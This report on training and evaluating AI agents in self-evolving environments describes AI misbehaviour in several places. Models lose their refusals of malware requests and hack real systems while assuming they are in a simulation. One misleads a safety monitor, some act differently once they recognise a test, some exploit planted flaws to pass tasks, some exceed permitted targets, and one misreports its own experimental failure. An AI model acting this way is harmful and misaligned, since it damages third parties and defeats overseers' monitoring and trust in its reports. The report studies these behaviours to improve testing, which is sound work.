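Loss of caution does more damage if the agent has also become more capable. Absolute Zero training raised the smaller coding model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 19.9 to 31.7 per cent, while the model almost stopped refusing to write malicious software. If training revealed the extra ability rather than creating it, anyone with the original model might be able to bring it out with better prompts or more attempts.

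A single test can't show whether training created a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. The larger coding model solved none of the 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before Absolute Zero training and seven afterwards, although it had practised only on programs. But before training it had already solved 54.8 per cent of the problems in MATH500, an easier mathematics test, so it had plainly learned a lot of mathematics earlier. If it originally had a 2 per cent chance of solving a particular AIME problem, it would probably fail on one attempt but would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 50. Training that raised the chance to 40 per cent would make an existing ability more reliable.

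GRPO tends to bring out abilities the agent already has, because it can reinforce a full solution only after the agent has produced one. Several rounds can still add new abilities. An agent that masters an easy version of a task may begin to succeed occasionally at a harder one, and the next round can reinforce those successes. Imitation can add abilities more directly, because a teacher can demonstrate solutions that the agent would almost never find on its own.

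*Agent-World* claims broad improvements on tests it didn't train for. Its 8-billion-parameter agent beat untrained Qwen3-8B on two versions each of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and on several web search tests. The paper describes the gains in search and coding as the largest outside its main benchmarks, but shows them only in a plot. It gives figures for three other tests. On Claw-Eval, which covers everyday assistant work, the agent scored 30.5 per cent, compared with 25.6 for Qwen3-8B. It also beat Qwen3-8B on SkillsBench, scoring 9.2 per cent, and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, scoring 6.5 per cent.

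These gains don't show what the self-evolving loop contributed. The agent had first learned to imitate a stronger model, and the paper reports no scores from between that stage and reinforcement learning. It also doesn't report how often Qwen3-8B would succeed if given many attempts, so we can't tell whether the agent gained new abilities or became more reliable at using existing ones. Practice in simulated services doesn't always help with programming. The agent that Song and colleagues trained did worse than Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified and the first version of Terminal-Bench.

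The results provide even less evidence about dangerous abilities. Breaking into a computer requires using a command line, programming and persisting over many steps, so improvement in these areas could make an agent better at hacking. Hacking also requires knowledge of weaknesses in software, which an agent doesn't learn by booking hotels. *Agent-World* reports no test of hacking or any other dangerous ability, so its results don't show that the agent acquired one or that training on harmless services is safe.

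### Mapping abilities with generated tasks

Tools that generate training tasks can also help look for abilities that nobody has thought to test. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model as a "scientist" that invents tasks to find out what a second model, the "subject", can do. The same model can play both roles. The scientist looks for tasks that differ from earlier ones in an interesting way, and software groups the results into areas of success and failure. Applied to models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the method generated thousands of tasks across dozens of areas. In surveys, people mostly agreed with its automatic scores.

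The diagnosis step in a self-evolving environment does something similar, but it looks only for failures in the work the agent is meant to learn. A search for abilities would also record surprising successes on other tasks. If training on calendar and booking tasks made the agent better at guessing passwords, for example, those tasks wouldn't reveal it.

The method is limited by the model that writes the tasks. A scientist that refuses to write hacking tasks will leave hacking abilities unmapped, and one that can't check the answers may record a convincing failure as a success. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that an ability is absent, since a different prompt or a little training might reveal it. A single success may be luck, so *ProbeAgent*'s method of testing a suspected weakness on several sibling tasks could help here too.

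### Leaving subjects out of training

Developers can try to prevent a dangerous ability by removing the material that teaches it. This matters most for models whose weights (their trained parameters) anyone can download, because their refusals offer little protection and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. Some models rarely refuse at all. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi-K3, the model that writes tasks for Wang and colleagues, helped develop software exploits and carry out attacks without objecting.

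A self-evolving environment gives developers an unusually direct way to exclude a subject. *Agent-World* starts from a list of themes, so its developers could delete those that involve network security before the system builds any services. They would also have to check what later rounds add, because a diagnosis could lead to tasks in an excluded subject and the research agent can bring in new material from the web. Even then, the agent being trained could gain general skills that hacking needs, such as persistence over many steps, and it might lose useful ones, such as recognising an attack.

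### When an agent takes the real internet for a simulation

An agent that has practised in simulated services may later be unable to tell whether a service is real. Four incidents at Anthropic show how dangerous this can be, although they happened during cybersecurity tests rather than self-evolving training. Anthropic described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). Its later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), added a fourth and examined why the models had acted as they did.

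In each test, a Claude model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target computer. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
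- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise. It had tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
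- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and been reckless. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped the attack only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most replays.

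This is relevant to self-evolving training because mistakes in a simulated service have no real consequences. An agent gets no reward for stopping to ask whether a customer's account is real, but it may complete the task if it carries on. Training could therefore teach an agent to treat doubtful evidence as a sign that it is in a simulation. Anthropic looked for this effect in its own reinforcement learning. It found examples of biased reasoning, but they didn't become more common during training, and it couldn't identify a single cause. Adding training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the problem. The risk is plausible for self-evolving environments, but nobody has shown that they create it.

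Such environments do make it harder for an agent to tell what is real. Simulated and real services share an interface through MCP, which removes one clue. *Agent-World* also mixes genuine records, such as the Enron emails, with invented ones. An agent trained there learns that a real company's name doesn't mean the service is real, which could encourage the kind of mistake Opus 4.7 made.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the model that reviews its work. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems missed the attack in the Mythos 5 run because the reasoning in the log led it to treat the environment as simulated. A diagnosis model that reads an agent's logs could make the same mistake and record a reckless action as harmless.

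Mistaking a simulation for reality is safer at the time than the reverse, because at worst the agent is needlessly cautious. But an agent that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, which is a problem for developers. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it's unclear how often they would take such an action on a real system.

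A self-evolving environment could train agents to stop when they can't finish a task within their permissions. Anthropic has added a test of this kind, in which the only solution lies outside the permitted systems. A task generator could write similar exercises for ordinary services, such as a refund that the agent can complete only by using another employee's login. The environment could then reward the agent for stopping and reporting the problem, which earns nothing in tasks that reward only completion.

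Developers also need to isolate the services from the internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It would not have prevented a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Isolation can also fail. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

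## How to test an agent that keeps retraining

An agent in a self-evolving environment might pass half of its arena tasks in each of three rounds. It may have learned nothing, or it may have improved as fast as the tasks became harder. The arena's scores don't distinguish these cases, because each round has different tasks.

One remedy is to keep every version of the agent and test each one on the tasks from every round. The table gives invented success rates, in per cent.

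| Agent | Round 1 tasks | Round 2 tasks | Round 3 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| After one round | 62 | 50 | 41 |
| After two rounds | 69 | 60 | 50 |

The loop records only the three 50s on the diagonal, but every column shows the agent improving.

Some of that improvement may still be false, because the same software generated the training and arena tasks and can put the same mistakes in both.

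Because the loop picks services with low scores, the agent can also seem to improve when it hasn't, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds half the time in every service, the five or so services that look weak by chance have an average score of 18 per cent. The system then trains the agent on those services. In the next round they will average 50 per cent even if the training did nothing, which looks like a gain of 32 points.

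### A design that can measure progress

Before the first round, developers should set aside some services for testing and keep them out of the training loop. A collection of nearly 2,000 services probably contains several hotel services with similar tools, so it is safer to hold back all of them than just one. The models that diagnose failures and write tasks should get no records from the held-out services. Developers can also overfit a system to a test by adjusting it each time they see the score, so they need one held-out set for decisions during development and another that they use only at the end.

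The test tasks should come from a different method than the training tasks. For MCPMark, Wu and colleagues had domain experts and AI agents write the 127 tasks together. Using a different model with the same pipeline would take less work, but the two models might share some mistakes. Testers should also try several correct and incorrect solutions on each check, which is practical for a few hundred test tasks but not for thousands of training tasks.

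To test whether diagnosing an agent's failures helps, developers need a control agent that starts from the same parameters and gets the same number of attempts and updates. It should train on new tasks of the same difficulty from the same writer, but the writer should know only how often the control agent succeeds, not how it fails. Comparing this agent with a second control agent that keeps practising the original tasks would show how much new tasks help without a diagnosis.

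Developers should also train each agent several times, because chance affects which attempts succeed and therefore what the agent learns. If scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points from this variation alone. Five runs of each method reduce it to 1.9 points.

Picking the saved version with the best test score inflates the result. Developers can avoid this by choosing a version using a separate set of tasks, or by fixing the number of training steps in advance. None of the self-evolving systems in the earlier sections uses all these precautions.

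The test conditions also have to stay the same. In April 2026, Scale, which runs MCP-Atlas, introduced a better judge model, began to retry tool calls after temporary errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. It then rescored every model on its leaderboard. Developers who change the test for a retraining agent would likewise have to rescore its earlier versions, which is another reason to keep them.

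Technical faults can look like failures by the agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the software timed out or the scoring program was unavailable, the model got a zero, as if it had painted badly. The developer fixed this by excluding those attempts from training. Excluding attempts from a test is riskier because, if the longest ones time out most often, the test loses its hardest tasks and the score rises. It is better to run those attempts again.

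### How many tasks a test needs

If the test tasks are a random sample and the agent attempts each one once, the standard error of its success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 7.1 points with 50 tasks and 2.2 points with 500. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so an agent that solves 25 of 50 tasks could have a true success rate of anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent.

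Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives such ranges for a benchmark of 30 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 28 per cent of them in September 2026, with a range of 13 to 42, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 40 per cent in November, with a range of 24 to 56. The 12-point gap is hardly larger than its standard error, which is about 11 points if the two results are independent.

Repeating attempts at the same tasks helps less than adding tasks. For example, an agent might solve half of the tasks 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. With 50 tasks, making four attempts at each instead of one would reduce the standard error from 7.1 to 6.0 points. More attempts could never bring it below 5.7, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test.

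Testing both versions of an agent on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. If the new version solves eight of 50 tasks that the old one failed, and fails three that the old one solved, its score has risen by 10 percentage points. The standard error of this gain is 6.5 points, compared with about 10 if the two versions had been tested on different tasks.

In banking, Wang and colleagues found a gain of five points over ordinary GRPO on a test of 40 tasks, with three attempts at each. If results change on about a fifth of the tasks, as in the example above, a test needs nearly 700 tasks to detect a gain of that size four times out of five.

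### When the tools change

An agent may do well in a sealed service and still fail when the service's tools change, as real tools often do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) monitored MCP servers hosted through Smithery, the directory that supplied some of *Agent-World*'s themes. The share of servers that worked fell from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth. *MCPEvol-Bench* also traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and dropped another 22.1 per cent.

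MCPEvol-Bench tests how well agents cope with such changes, using 201 tasks on 123 servers. Claude Opus 4.5 edits the servers' code, making one change per round, and has to preserve what the tools could already do. It chooses from 11 types of change at three levels:

- *Tools*: adding, replacing, deleting or integrating them.
- *Parameters*, the inputs that a tool accepts: adding some, removing some, changing the limits on their values, or restructuring them.
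- *Descriptions*: rewriting the text that explains a tool, its parameters, or both.

A judge model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 for how well it fulfils the task. The table shows average scores for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 changes | After 5 changes | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
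| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The three best models were almost equal on the original servers, but only Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its score. The smallest model lost nothing, probably because it completed few of the tasks to begin with. A small loss is therefore a good sign only if the agent also scores well.

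Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, integrating tools by 0.90 and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81. Deleting a tool lowered them by only 0.13. The agents rarely made more formatting mistakes in their calls, but their planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35 per cent.

In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original search tool accepted city names, and the agent found the trains from every station. After the change, the tool still accepted city names, but its description also mentioned station codes that another tool could supply. The agent looked up one station in each city and missed the trains from all the others.

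The experiment somewhat favours the original servers, because the researchers kept only tasks that had worked on them. This bias can't easily explain why scores fell again between the third and fifth changes. Their check on real updates is less convincing. GPT-5.4 did better after the developers' updates, scoring 7.56 on current versions of real servers and 6.63 on historical ones. The older versions may have lacked tools that the tasks needed. The result shows that scores depend on the version of a server, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates harm an agent.

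Liu and colleagues tested released models, but their method would also work in a self-evolving environment. Developers could test the agent before and after training, on both original and altered services. If training added 15 points on the original services and only 3 on the altered ones, most of the gain would come from familiarity with particular tools.

The wording of a request can matter even more than the tools. The company Turing built Calendar Gym, in which an agent schedules meetings while seeing only part of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the tasks gave the calendars' exact identifiers, but about 40 per cent of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. A customer will ask for "the design team's calendar" and won't know its identifier, so a test that supplies identifiers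 greatly overstates how useful the agent would be.

Testing the agent on both wordings of each task shows how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right record. Some descriptions may fit two calendars, in which case the agent can only guess or ask, so a person should confirm that each description fits just one.

### Benchmark scores and usable work

Public benchmarks provide an outside check, because the people who build a training loop usually don't write them. Half of the 1,000 tasks in the MCP-Atlas benchmark are private, so developers can't train on them directly. In June 2026, the best model on Scale's leaderboard passed 83.6 per cent of the tasks, most of which take three to six tool calls.

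The agent that Gao and colleagues trained scored 66.9 per cent on MCPMark, higher than the best model in Wu and colleagues' original comparison, and 53.4 per cent on Toolathlon. It has only 27 billion parameters, so the largest models may well score higher on both.

Some benchmarks are flawed. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published benchmark reviews in which it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge four others (summarised in *The Epoch Brief* by Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

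A high rank also doesn't mean that an agent's work is good enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but an employee who handed in any of that work would have had to revise it.

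Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six newer models met the standard for employees either. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The tasks are few and come from a single organisation, so the models could rank differently elsewhere, but their shortfall from the employee standard is harder to dismiss.

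Partial scores can hide this distance. On the Android benchmark, GPT-6 Astra got 82 per cent of the way to a solution on average but completed only 28 per cent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 81 per cent of the way and completed 40 per cent of the tasks.

In the Epoch AI tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. In a self-evolving system, a diagnosis model that made the same mistake would write training tasks for a weakness the agent doesn't have.

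Hong and colleagues also dropped a simple chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it makes the average harder to compare over time, as in the arena. Developers who want to follow one agent should keep the tasks it has mastered.

A comparable test for an airline's agent could use real booking requests on copies of real accounts, and the staff who normally handle such requests could grade the results. With only 30 requests, the sampling error would be large, but the test would still be useful because the staff could find kinds of failure that don't occur in any generated task.

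### What to measure besides success

An agent can pass more tasks while becoming less cautious or exploiting more flaws, so developers should also test for both problems after every round of retraining. To measure refusals, they need a fixed set of harmful requests that the agent could carry out with its tools, such as issuing a fraudulent refund. They also need harmless requests that look similar, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

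Testers should compare each version with both the original agent and the previous version. A two-point drop in one round is hard to distinguish from chance, even with 500 requests, but ten such drops add up to 20 points.

Developers can plant flaws to test whether the agent has learned to exploit checks, but they need several kinds because a model may exploit one and ignore another. Roth and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 read a game's hidden solution in 10 per cent of runs, but read an opponent's instructions left in a file in 60 per cent. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solutions but exploited bugs in the games' code in 28 per cent of runs.

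Roth and colleagues also report a model's win rate in games where it doesn't exploit a flaw. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, 30 of them through a planted flaw. Of the other 70, it passed 50, or 71 per cent. This figure is probably too high, because models tend to exploit flaws in harder games. If the agent had worked honestly on all 100 tasks, it might have passed anywhere from 50 to 80. Running the same tasks without the flaws would measure its honest pass rate directly.

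The tests also need to cover abilities outside the agent's job, both useful ones it might lose, such as making simple function calls, and dangerous ones it might gain, such as hacking. Running each task many times helps distinguish a new ability from an existing one that has only become more reliable.

Developers should also test whether the agent stays within its permissions when it can't finish a task otherwise, as Anthropic now does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar test, in which the model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. How reassuring a zero is depends on the number of cases, since the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 cases without a violation.

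The loop must not train on any of these tests. If a test reveals a problem, developers should correct it with different examples and use the original test only to check whether the correction worked. They should also expect false alarms. If 20 independent measures each raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, at least one will do so in about 64 per cent of rounds. Developers can guard against this with little effort by rechecking surprising results on new tasks.

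### Who does this now

Papers on self-evolving environments mostly report success rates, and much of the evidence that agents become less cautious comes from other researchers who tested them later. The largest AI companies test for more than success rates, but they publish most of their results for each release, not each round of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers refusals in agent tasks, a honeypot (a planted opportunity to cheat) and a broken search tool that gives the model a chance to deceive the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as the ability to improve AI systems.

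OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning training runs of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The system first uses probes to check a model's internal activity for warning signs. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation can follow before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

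Monitoring can catch an exploit on the day the agent discovers it, which a test at the end of a round can't. But it covers only situations that arise in training. If no customer asks for a fraudulent refund, monitoring can't show whether the agent would refuse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines monitoring with fixed tests and with auditing that tries to provoke bad behaviour.

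A test is useful only if a bad result can stop the training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reported that OpenAI had already paused one such run, Astra's, for two weeks because the company's unreleased models showed signs of misalignment.

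Smaller projects can't copy all of this, but they can repeat a short safety test during training, as Shao and colleagues did every ten steps.
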